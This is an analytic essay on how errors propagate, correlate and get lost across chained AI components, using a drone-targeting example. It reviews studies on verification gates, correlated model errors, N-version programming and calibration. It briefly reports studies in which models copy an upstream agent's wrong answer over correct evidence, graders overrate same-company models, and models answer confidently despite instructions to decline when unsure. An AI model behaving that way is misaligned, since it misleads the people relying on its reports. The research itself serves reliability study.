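The financial chain also used old models. All four agents in the detection experiment ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Detection at the first step ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for the much newer Qwen3.5, so better models do detect more. Singh and Pawar project that Qwen3.5's rate would still fall to between 60% and 65% by the last step, but they assumed that it would decay as GPT-4o's did and did not measure it.

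### Checks along the way against one check at the end

Singh and Pawar used the Gemini version to test verification gates, which check one layer's result against its source before passing it to the next. Each gate was a simple program that compared the numbers in an agent's text with reference figures and attached corrections for the next agent. With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report. A single check at the end reduced this to 58.4%, while a gate at each of the three handovers reduced it to 16.2%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it is done at all.

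The comparison doesn't establish that. The final check could report errors but not change the text, so it could not have lowered survival, and the 2.3-point difference must be chance variation between runs. The gates differed from the final check in both where they were placed and what they could do. A fair test would let the final check correct the errors it finds. In the detection experiment, matching against true figures still found 67.1% of the errors in the last text. If a final check had removed that share of the surviving 60.7%, about 20% would have remained, not far from the gates' 16.2%. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models.

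Errors are harder to catch once they are part of the prose, though by much less than Singh and Pawar suggest. Their three gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of 346 false figures, and they infer from the last result that 89.3% of errors escape once they are in the prose. But all three percentages are shares of the original 346, and many of those figures were already gone when the later gates ran. Only 24.6% were still in the writer's text when the last gate checked it. Of the figures still present at each gate, the gates caught about 78%, 74% and 43%.

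The same confusion affects the paper's formula for survival, which multiplies the three escape rates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%.

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar put the difference down to rounding and number formats. A simpler explanation is that the gates tended to catch and miss the same figures. Together they caught 76.9%, hardly more than the first gate alone, so 23.1% escaped all three. (Survival was lower than that because later agents left some of the false figures out.)

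Still, 96 of the 140 reports had no false figure with the gates, compared with 28 with the final check. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) reports a similar contrast, with checks at every stage reducing propagation by 82.1% and checks on the output reducing it by 18.5%. But the financial gates had an unusual advantage because the experimenters already had the right figures. In about a third of the cases the gates caught, the false number disappeared but the next agent failed to insert the right one. An assessment of enemy forces with a missing number is safer than one with a wrong number, provided the reader can see that the number is missing.

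### Agents that have the evidence and still copy the error

If access to evidence explains the opposite results, an agent that has the source should resist a wrong message. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* by giving a model a question and the evidence needed to answer it, such as text passages or a database description. Sometimes the model also saw an earlier agent's answer. The experiment covered five sets of questions and five receiving models, some of them from 2026.

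The receivers could answer 2,667 of the items correctly on their own. When they also saw the earlier agent's message, they got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong, and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and question set. In 77 of the 82 such cases the researchers examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the earlier agent, so the receivers were copying and not just distracted by the extra text. When the researchers reversed a message's conclusion but kept its evidence the same, accuracy shifted in line with the new conclusion in all 11 combinations they tried.

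Describing the message as unverified tool output made no measurable difference, and neither did an instruction to put the evidence first. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message did not help either. Saying where the error lay helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place had no effect.

Withholding messages doesn't solve the problem, because they are often useful. A correct answer from the earlier agent often helped the receiver succeed where it would have failed alone. On the database questions, removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points, but removing a correct one lowered it by about 21. A filter that removes suspicious messages therefore improves accuracy only if at least about two-thirds of the messages it removes are wrong. On another set of questions, removing a wrong message raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, and 94% of the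 removed messages would have to be wrong.

Access to evidence thus makes correction possible but not certain. In the two-rate model, a layer's accuracy when working alone is not a reliable estimate of its correction rate. A language model that identifies 90% of vehicles correctly from the drone's images may correct far fewer than 90% of the classifier's errors if it sees the classifier's label first. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, better earlier agents sent fewer wrong messages, but some receivers still gave up right answers when they received a wrong message.

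### Noticing an error and putting it right

A layer corrects an error when it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Its correction rate is the share of wrong answers it changes multiplied by the share of those changes that are right. A layer that changes 40% of wrong answers and gets a quarter of those changes right has a correction rate of 10%.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined how models revise their answers to mathematics and science test questions in two settings. In debates, three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds. In self-correction, one model reviewed its own answer. The researchers counted any changed answer as a "detection", whether or not the model had noticed a mistake. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the revised answers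 were wrong. The share of answers that models revised varied much more, from 1.3% to 21% in debates.

Adding agents or rounds can raise accuracy even when most revisions end up wrong, because swapping one wrong answer for another leaves the error share unchanged. Nilayam and colleagues argue that it can't, but when three copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% even though 84% of revised answers were wrong. They suggest that majority voting among the copies produced much of this gain.

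Revision does harm when a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The paper puts this at under 2% of revisions, but its own results imply a higher rate. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers and changed 126 of them, and 43 of the new answers were right. If the 2% figure held here, nearly all 126 would have been wrong before, and accuracy would have risen by about seven points. It fell by two, from 66.5% to 64.5%, which implies that about 55 of the revisions replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Answers that the scoring program couldn't read may explain some of this nine-point gap, but they made up fewer than 6% of answers, so they can't explain all of it.

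If the estimate of 55 is about right, GPT-4.1 changed 14% of its right answers to wrong ones (p) and corrected 22% of its wrong ones (c). At those rates, the two-rate model settles at 39% wrong. GPT-4.1 started below that level, at 33.5%, so the review raised its error rate. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, did much worse in debates on school mathematics. It corrected only about 1% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell from 42% to 33%.

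These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers switched off Gemini's extended reasoning. Stronger models may well have better rates. But a designer who adds a reviewing layer needs to measure both rates, not just how often the reviewer objects, on the answers that the layer will receive.

### Agents side by side and in loops

Some systems divide the work among several agents instead of passing it down a line. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five layouts in 260 configurations, with the same tools and computing budget for each. In the "independent" layout, agents work separately and the system combines their results. In the "centralized" layout, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results. Compared with a single agent, the independent layout amplified errors 17.2 times and the centralized one 4.4 times.

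The 17.2 can't mean that such teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, though people often quote it that way. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple bound. If n agents each handle a separate subtask, err independently, and spoil the result with any single error, the product rule applies, and the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. Failing 17.2 times as often would therefore take at least 18 agents, and a single agent would have to fail less than 6% of the time, because the team's failure rate can't exceed 100%. Kim and colleagues call their measure "trace-level" because it concerns errors in the record of the agents' intermediate work, many of which need not affect the outcome.

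The ratio of the two layouts' numbers is more useful than either number alone. If the coordinator's checking accounted for the entire difference, it would catch about 74% of the errors that the independent layout let through. Part of the difference may have other causes, such as the way the coordinator divides the work.

Task success depended heavily on the type of task. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts, the centralized layout performed 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every multi-agent layout performed 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. When the total computing budget is fixed, each agent in a team has less computing power, and messages between agents use some of it. A chain from image to recommendation resembles the planning tasks more than the financial ones.

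Errors can also grow when agents talk back to one another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) borrows a model from the study of epidemics. Let β be the rate at which an error spreads along a connection, δ the rate at which agents recover from it, and ρ a measure of how densely the network connects them. An error that starts small will grow if

βρ > δ.

For five agents who all exchange messages, ρ is 4. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, then βρ is 0.4, and the error initially grows by about 10% per round. If the recovery rate δ rises to 0.5, the error shrinks by 10% per round. In a one-way chain ρ is zero, because no message returns to an agent that has already handled it. An error can still travel the whole chain, but it can't reinforce itself. A stack loses that protection if, for example, the language model's assessments go into the database from which it later draws its "other reports".

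All these models assume that a whole system's behavior can be predicted from how its parts respond to errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested that assumption on six multi-agent workflows. They measured how each agent responded to different kinds of faulty input, combined the measurements in a model of the workflow, and predicted how strongly errors would affect the final answer. The predicted ranking of the test conditions correlated at 0.84 with the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match. A statistical model that predicted the final result without using the agents' individual responses reached 0.47. All the agents ran on models from the Qwen family, and a correct ranking can still get the size of every effect wrong. But a designer can use the ranking to decide where to look first, and Yu and colleagues also used their measurements to target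 repairs.

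## What happens when several components make the same mistake?

The usual protection against an unreliable component is a second one that does the same job. Suppose the drone carries two detectors that each miss 1% of vehicles, and the system reports a vehicle if either detector does. If their misses are independent, the system misses 0.01% of vehicles, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as mud on a lens they both use. These shared misses affect 0.1% of vehicles. The remaining misses, 0.9% for each detector, coincide only by chance, which adds 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.008%. Together the detectors now miss about 0.11% of vehicles, eleven times as many as before.

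Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If q is each detector's miss rate and β, the beta factor, is the share of misses with a shared cause, the joint miss rate is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)².

| Share of misses with a shared cause | Two detectors both miss | Three detectors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

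Adding a third detector cuts the system's misses by a factor of a hundred if the detectors' misses are independent, but it makes almost no difference if a tenth of the misses are shared by all of them, because adding detectors doesn't remove the shared misses.

The beta factor requires someone to sort misses by cause. A related formula needs only a record of who was wrong when. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it for pairs of language models. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

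p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two detectors at 1% and a correlation of 0.1, this also gives 0.11%.

### Silent failures, and an advantage in series

Many designs treat disagreement between two components as a warning. Swedish State Railways, for example, ran two separately written signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their results differed. A related rule in missile warning requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack.

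Disagreement between two detectors warns that one of them is wrong, but shared errors weaken this warning. If each detector misses 100 of 10,000 vehicles and their errors are independent, they disagree on 198 vehicles and both miss one. If a tenth of their misses are shared, they disagree on 178 and both miss 11. If all their misses are shared, they never disagree, and both miss 100. An operator who judged the detectors by how rarely they disagreed would think they were improving, even as the number of vehicles they both missed rose.

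The effect is the opposite in series, where every component must be right, so it helps if they fail on the same cases, as the detector and classifier did in the fog example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) includes data that show both effects. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong about a third of the time, measured against the majority view of 100 people.

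| | If errors were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| All nine right | 2.9% | 29.0% |
| All nine wrong | 0.004% | 5.1% |

If the nine models were layers that all had to be right, correlation between their errors would make success ten times as likely, but if they were backups for one another, it would make total failure more than a thousand times as likely.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

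The classic test of independence comes from conventional software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The reliability calculations for this method assumed that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind the gas tank example, doubted that. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it with one another.

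The program was a simple anti-missile system. It read up to 100 radar echoes, checked them against 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between versions so that they wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

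The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if these failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight versions failed.

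About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

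Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students at UCLA attacked the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections. They wrote that the students in the study had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own six-version experiment, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

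Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote then fails too. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, so it left less room for diversity than their own specification did. A later NASA experiment with 20 versions, developed by a method close to UCLA's, also found that failures were not independent.

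Knight and Leveson have the better case on independence, because their critics offered no measurement of coincident failures. But their data also show that redundancy was worthwhile, and they did not dismiss it. In their reply, they put the average failure rate of three versions voting together at 0.004%, about a seventeenth of a single version's 0.07%. Someone who assumed that the versions failed independently, at the same individual rates, would have expected about 0.0001%, nearly forty times lower than the real rate.

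### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs written to a specification that would fail on input x. A program picked at random fails with a probability equal to the average of θ over all inputs. Two programs picked at random both fail with a probability equal to the average of θ², which is

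(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the value we would expect if the components failed independently. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The argument also applies to detectors. Suppose two detectors share no parts, training data or designers. Each misses 0.5% of vehicles in clear weather and 10.5% in fog, and 5% of scenes are foggy, so each misses 1% overall. In any given weather their misses are independent. The share of vehicles that both miss is still

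0.95 × (0.5%)² + 0.05 × (10.5%)² = 0.058%,

nearly six times the 0.01% that independence would give. Separate development cannot remove this excess, because it comes from the fog.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs and a tenth of all programs fail on the hardest ones. A majority vote would need 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. They chose the distribution of difficulty themselves because nobody had measured one. They also showed that adding programs can do harm, because if 60% of programs get an input wrong, a vote among more of them is more likely to be wrong on that input.

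One way to reduce shared failures is to use components that tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions developed by deliberately different methods. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose a camera tends to fail in fog and a radar tends to fail beside steel fences. If fog is no more common near fences than elsewhere, the two sensors may fail together no more often than if their failures were independent. If fences are rarer where fog is common, the sensors may fail together even less often.

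### Language models that are wrong together

In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

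Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Versions from different tools and in different languages had the same fault, and they often failed on exactly the same inputs.

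The broadest evidence on language models comes from exam questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong options |
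|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, agreement rose by about 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but by only about two when they came from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company had the larger effect, at about seven points compared with about five for accuracy.

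This trend has at least two possible explanations. Better models may be growing more alike, or they may have stopped making the easy mistakes, so that most of the questions they still get wrong have a very tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key. With a wrong key, correct answers are counted as shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for wrong keys in a different task, estimating quantities. Only 5.5% of the items had suspect answers, and removing them changed the models' average error by about 5%, so wrong keys were not the main cause there.

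The trend means that joint failures will fall more slowly than individual accuracy suggests. Two strong models can still fail together less often than two weak ones. Two models that each err independently on 20% of cases are both wrong on 4%, while two that each err on 3% are both wrong on at most 3%, even if they share every error.

Forecasters' errors can correlate strongly even when they share no misconception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (coded as 0 or 1), and all three models faced the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. The high correlations in this study partly reflect how unpredictable the questions were.

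### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Kohli converts correlation into an effective number of votes. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In the experiment on sentence pairs, the correlation φ between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

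Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the first set. This does not necessarily contradict Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which an item's difficulty is how many of the models fail on it. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and an item that is easy for people may still mislead most models.

Copies of a single model help even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their joint forecasts were no more accurate than one agent's. Averaging many of a model's answers to the same question reduces random variation but doesn't remove the errors they all share.

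Average correlation between pairs can also understate how often every model in a large group fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or any other rule, could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key or the grading program would also have made every model appear to fail.

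### Where shared errors come from

Components that share an input can fail together. If two detectors use one camera, mud on the lens affects both, even if their training differed. Likewise, if a route planner and a language model both use a map database that still shows a bridge destroyed by floods, their outputs will appear to confirm each other.

Shared training data is harder to spot. Two companies might train separate detectors on the same public images, none of which shows a stack of drainage pipes, and both detectors might then mistake such a stack for a rocket launcher. Language models can also share mistakes because they learn from large, overlapping parts of the internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that forecasts may be correlated because of overlapping data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture, but it does not test which of these matters.

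Sometimes several products run on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies adapt, and a buyer may not know this. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. A common origin would explain the match, though the data can't prove it. If a commander bought one product to write assessments and the other to check them, the second might repeat the first one's errors instead of catching them.

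Researchers call this wider pattern algorithmic monoculture, the use of the same algorithm, or very similar ones, by many decision-makers. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user while its correlated failures make everyone worse off overall. Much of the later work concerns hiring. In a simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, 20 firms each used a language model to invite the top quarter of applicants to interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

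*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that the common objections to monoculture fail and that the remaining ones are not decisive. Raghavan is one of the two researchers who formalised the concern. The argument is about hiring, lending and criminal justice, where the question is whether it's acceptable for many separate decisions to come from one algorithm. It does not carry over easily to a second detector or a reviewing model, which exists only to catch the first model's mistakes.

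A grader can also share errors with the model it grades. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that each grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. In software, a shared error can persist through a whole process. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a flaw that one AI model introduces while writing a program, overlooks while defending it and fails to test for, because the same blind spot affects all three steps.

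### What diversity has been shown to buy

The simplest precaution is to buy the second model from a different company, but this seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using small classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models. A second model that differs more from the first can also be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit.

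Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict shared mistakes than checking whether models have the same maker. They measured how well two models' responses to ordinary chat prompts compress together, which indicates how similarly the models build their text. Pairs that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten sets of test questions. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, a much smaller improvement than independent errors would bring.

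Ron and colleagues report a larger gain from voting on their AI-written programs. They formed every group of three, and the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131. Most of this drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Just over two thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, close to the 419 inputs on which many of the faulty programs failed together. Voting removed the errors that only one member made, but few of those that many programs shared.

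On some tasks, a majority vote is less accurate than a good single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

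Consistency checks can still detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Depending on the data, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the errors that models shared in their written answers. It could not detect the rest, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because those answers are consistent.

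When failures must be very rare, it is hard to establish how much a second component improves reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that components fail independently at such low failure rates. The two detectors at the start of this section show the difficulty on a small scale. A shared cause behind just 1% of their misses would double their joint miss rate, but in a trial with 10,000 vehicles, the expected number of joint misses would rise only from one to two.

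## What is lost when one component hands its result to the next?

Suppose the drone photographs a vehicle under a camouflage net. The classifier assigns a probability of 60% to "truck" and 40% to "rocket launcher", and passes on only the more likely label. The language model then writes that a truck is standing beside the northern road, and the ranking model puts the convoy's usual route first. Each layer would pass its own test, because the classifier chose the better of its two labels and the sentence matches the data the language model received. But the 40% probability of a launcher was not passed on, and no later layer can recover it from the word "truck".

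### A label or a probability

Suppose the classifier labels 100 objects "truck" and passes on the labels without the probabilities. It gave 80 of them a 99% probability of being trucks and the other 20 a 60% probability. If those probabilities are accurate, the first group contains about 0.8 launchers on average and the second contains about 8. The convoy loses 1 point for a detour and 20 for driving past a launcher, so a detour is worthwhile whenever the chance of a launcher is above 5%.

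| What the ranking model uses | What it recommends | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The label, treated as fact | Never a detour | 176 |
| The label and the classifier's average accuracy | Always a detour | 100 |
| The probability for each object | A detour for the 20 doubtful objects | 36 |

Probabilities matter even more when a later layer combines evidence. Say the drone photographs one object three times. The classifier gives "truck" 60% on the first two images and 5% on the third, after the net has slipped. Two of the three labels are "truck", so a majority vote picks "truck". But if trucks and launchers are equally common and the images' errors are independent, the odds in favour of a launcher are

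(0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.95/0.05) = 8.4,

which is a probability of 89%. The vote gave two weak indications more weight than one strong one.

### Confidence that means what it states

All this assumes that the probabilities are accurate. A component is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated model detects objects with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% of those detections should be correct (Burton, 2022, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*).

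Suppose an overconfident classifier assigns its label a probability of 99% for all 100 objects, although about nine of them are launchers. A ranking model that uses this figure never recommends a detour, so the loss is 176 points, the same as with the bare label. Using the classifier's average accuracy instead of its score would have given a better result.

Engineers can correct overconfidence if they have test results. If the classifier is right 91% of the time when it reports 99%, they can replace the 99% with 91%. The score is then calibrated, but it is still the same for every object, so the ranking model can't use it to separate doubtful objects from clear ones, and the cost only falls to 100. To be useful, a score must be calibrated and also differ between easy and hard cases.

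A chain of calibrated layers can still be badly calibrated as a whole. Suppose the language model reports 95% confidence, and 95% of its sentences match the data it received. If those data are right only 60% of the time, about 57% of the sentences are true. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) proposes a way to track uncertainty through groups of language-model agents. It argues that the usual methods treat each output in isolation, so an output can look confident even though it rests on a wrong input.

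### What gets lost in text

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) names the problem that arises when an agent makes an uncertain decision and passes on only the result. Later agents then reason from that result, check against it and act on it as if it were settled.

Attaching a confidence score to the text is of limited help. Suppose the drone's assessment reads, "One rocket launcher is in position beside the northern road, within range of the bridge (confidence 60%)." The 60% could refer to the type of vehicle, its position or the range. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes this risk of a number being passed on without its link to what it qualifies. The sentence also leaves out what the other 40% consists of, and a truck would call for a different response from a pile of pipes. *LProp* (2026) likewise points out that a bare score omits the alternatives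 a later step needs to revise the judgment. Describing every alternative in full, however, makes each later input longer and more expensive.

Short handovers leave out more than doubt. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) compared a single call to a language model with a pipeline of several calls, each dependent on what the previous one had written. The pipelines were up to 40.5 percentage points less accurate. A four-stage pipeline did measurably worse than the single call for 17 of 20 models on competition mathematics and for 16 of 20 on arithmetic word problems.

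Most of the loss seems to come from details of the problem that an early stage left out. Where the loss exceeded five points, showing a later stage the original problem recovered a median of 63% of it. On the word problems, adding a similar amount of irrelevant text instead recovered nothing. The wording of one stage's instruction could change the loss from 4.5 to 36.5 points for one model. These are mathematics problems, where one omitted relationship can make the problem unsolvable, so the figures may not apply to intelligence reports. But an assessment that leaves out which of two trucks was towing the other could cause a similar failure.

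### How often leading models guess

A language model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of how often models do so. The models answer hard factual questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering, without any tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. The test's "hallucination rate" is

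wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals).

It is the share of questions the model answered wrongly out of all those it failed to answer correctly, rather than out of all the answers it gave.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, at its highest effort setting. But the next layer receives only the answers a model gives, so the share of those that are wrong matters more. The table combines published figures with a few calculated from them, marked "about". Every figure in the last column is calculated and leaves out partly right answers.

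| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but it has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5. Still, a smaller share of Fable's answers are wrong, because it fails on fewer questions. Argon's answers are the most reliable of the four models, but it answers only about half the questions correctly.

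The test measures recall from memory, whereas the drone's language model works from data it receives, so these rates don't predict how often it would invent a launcher. They do show that several of the best models often answer when they should have declined, despite being instructed to decline. A later layer therefore can't treat an answer as evidence that the model had good grounds for it. Few tests look at this in longer tasks. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), most benchmarks score whether an agent completes its task, not whether it signals that it is likely to fail.

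### When nobody knows how good a component is

A handover can hide doubt about a component's average performance as well as about single cases. Mezzi and colleagues studied this in pipelines that find and repair vulnerable code. They collected 2,328 values of recall from 115 publications on AI vulnerability detectors. The values ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.74. Since the range and mean don't determine how recall is distributed, the researchers calculated bounds that cover every distribution consistent with them. They then simulated what a pipeline would achieve at each bound. If the repair tool fixes half of the vulnerable code it receives, the pipeline as a whole fixes between 3% and 50%.

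AIBugHunter is a real pipeline whose developers had tested its detector and its repair tool separately but not together. The detector's published recall is 0.86, and the repair tool succeeds 44% of the time. Of 879 vulnerable samples, the detector should therefore flag 756, and the tool should repair 333 of those. In a simulation that treated recall as uncertain, the pipeline's success rate ranged from 3% to 47%.

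Mezzi and colleagues compare this range with the 44%, but that is the repair tool's rate on the code it receives. The pipeline's own rate is 333 out of 879, or 38%, because the detector misses 123 samples. The low end of the range is also very pessimistic, because it assumes that a detector with a measured recall of 0.86 may perform as badly as the worst in the literature. The high end must include some chance variation, because even perfect recall would give only 44%. The range fairly describes what a buyer knows before testing the detector on their own code, but someone who multiplies two published figures and passes on only "38%" omits that uncertainty.

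### Improvements that make the system worse

A later component also adapts to consistent patterns in the earlier one's output. Suppose a drone's detector draws its boxes slightly too large, and the classifier has learned that a truck fills about four fifths of a box while a launcher fills nearly all of it. The detector's developers then release a version with tighter boxes. It scores better on their test, but trucks now fill the whole box, so the classifier starts labeling them as launchers.

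Retraining the classifier on the new boxes would fix this. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that a better component can make a system worse even after every later model has been retrained. To explain how, they split the later model's error into parts. Let L be its error in the system, and L\* the lowest error that any model could achieve from the raw data. Lᵥ is the lowest that any model could achieve from the earlier model's output, and Lₕ is the lowest that this particular type of later model could achieve from that output. Then

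L − L\* = (Lᵥ − L\*) + (Lₕ − Lᵥ) + (L − Lₕ).

The first difference, the upstream error, is large when the earlier model's output lacks something the later task needs. The second, the approximation error, is large when the later model is too simple to use what it receives. The third, the estimation error, is large when there are too few training examples. A change that improves the earlier model's results on its own test can still increase any of these errors.

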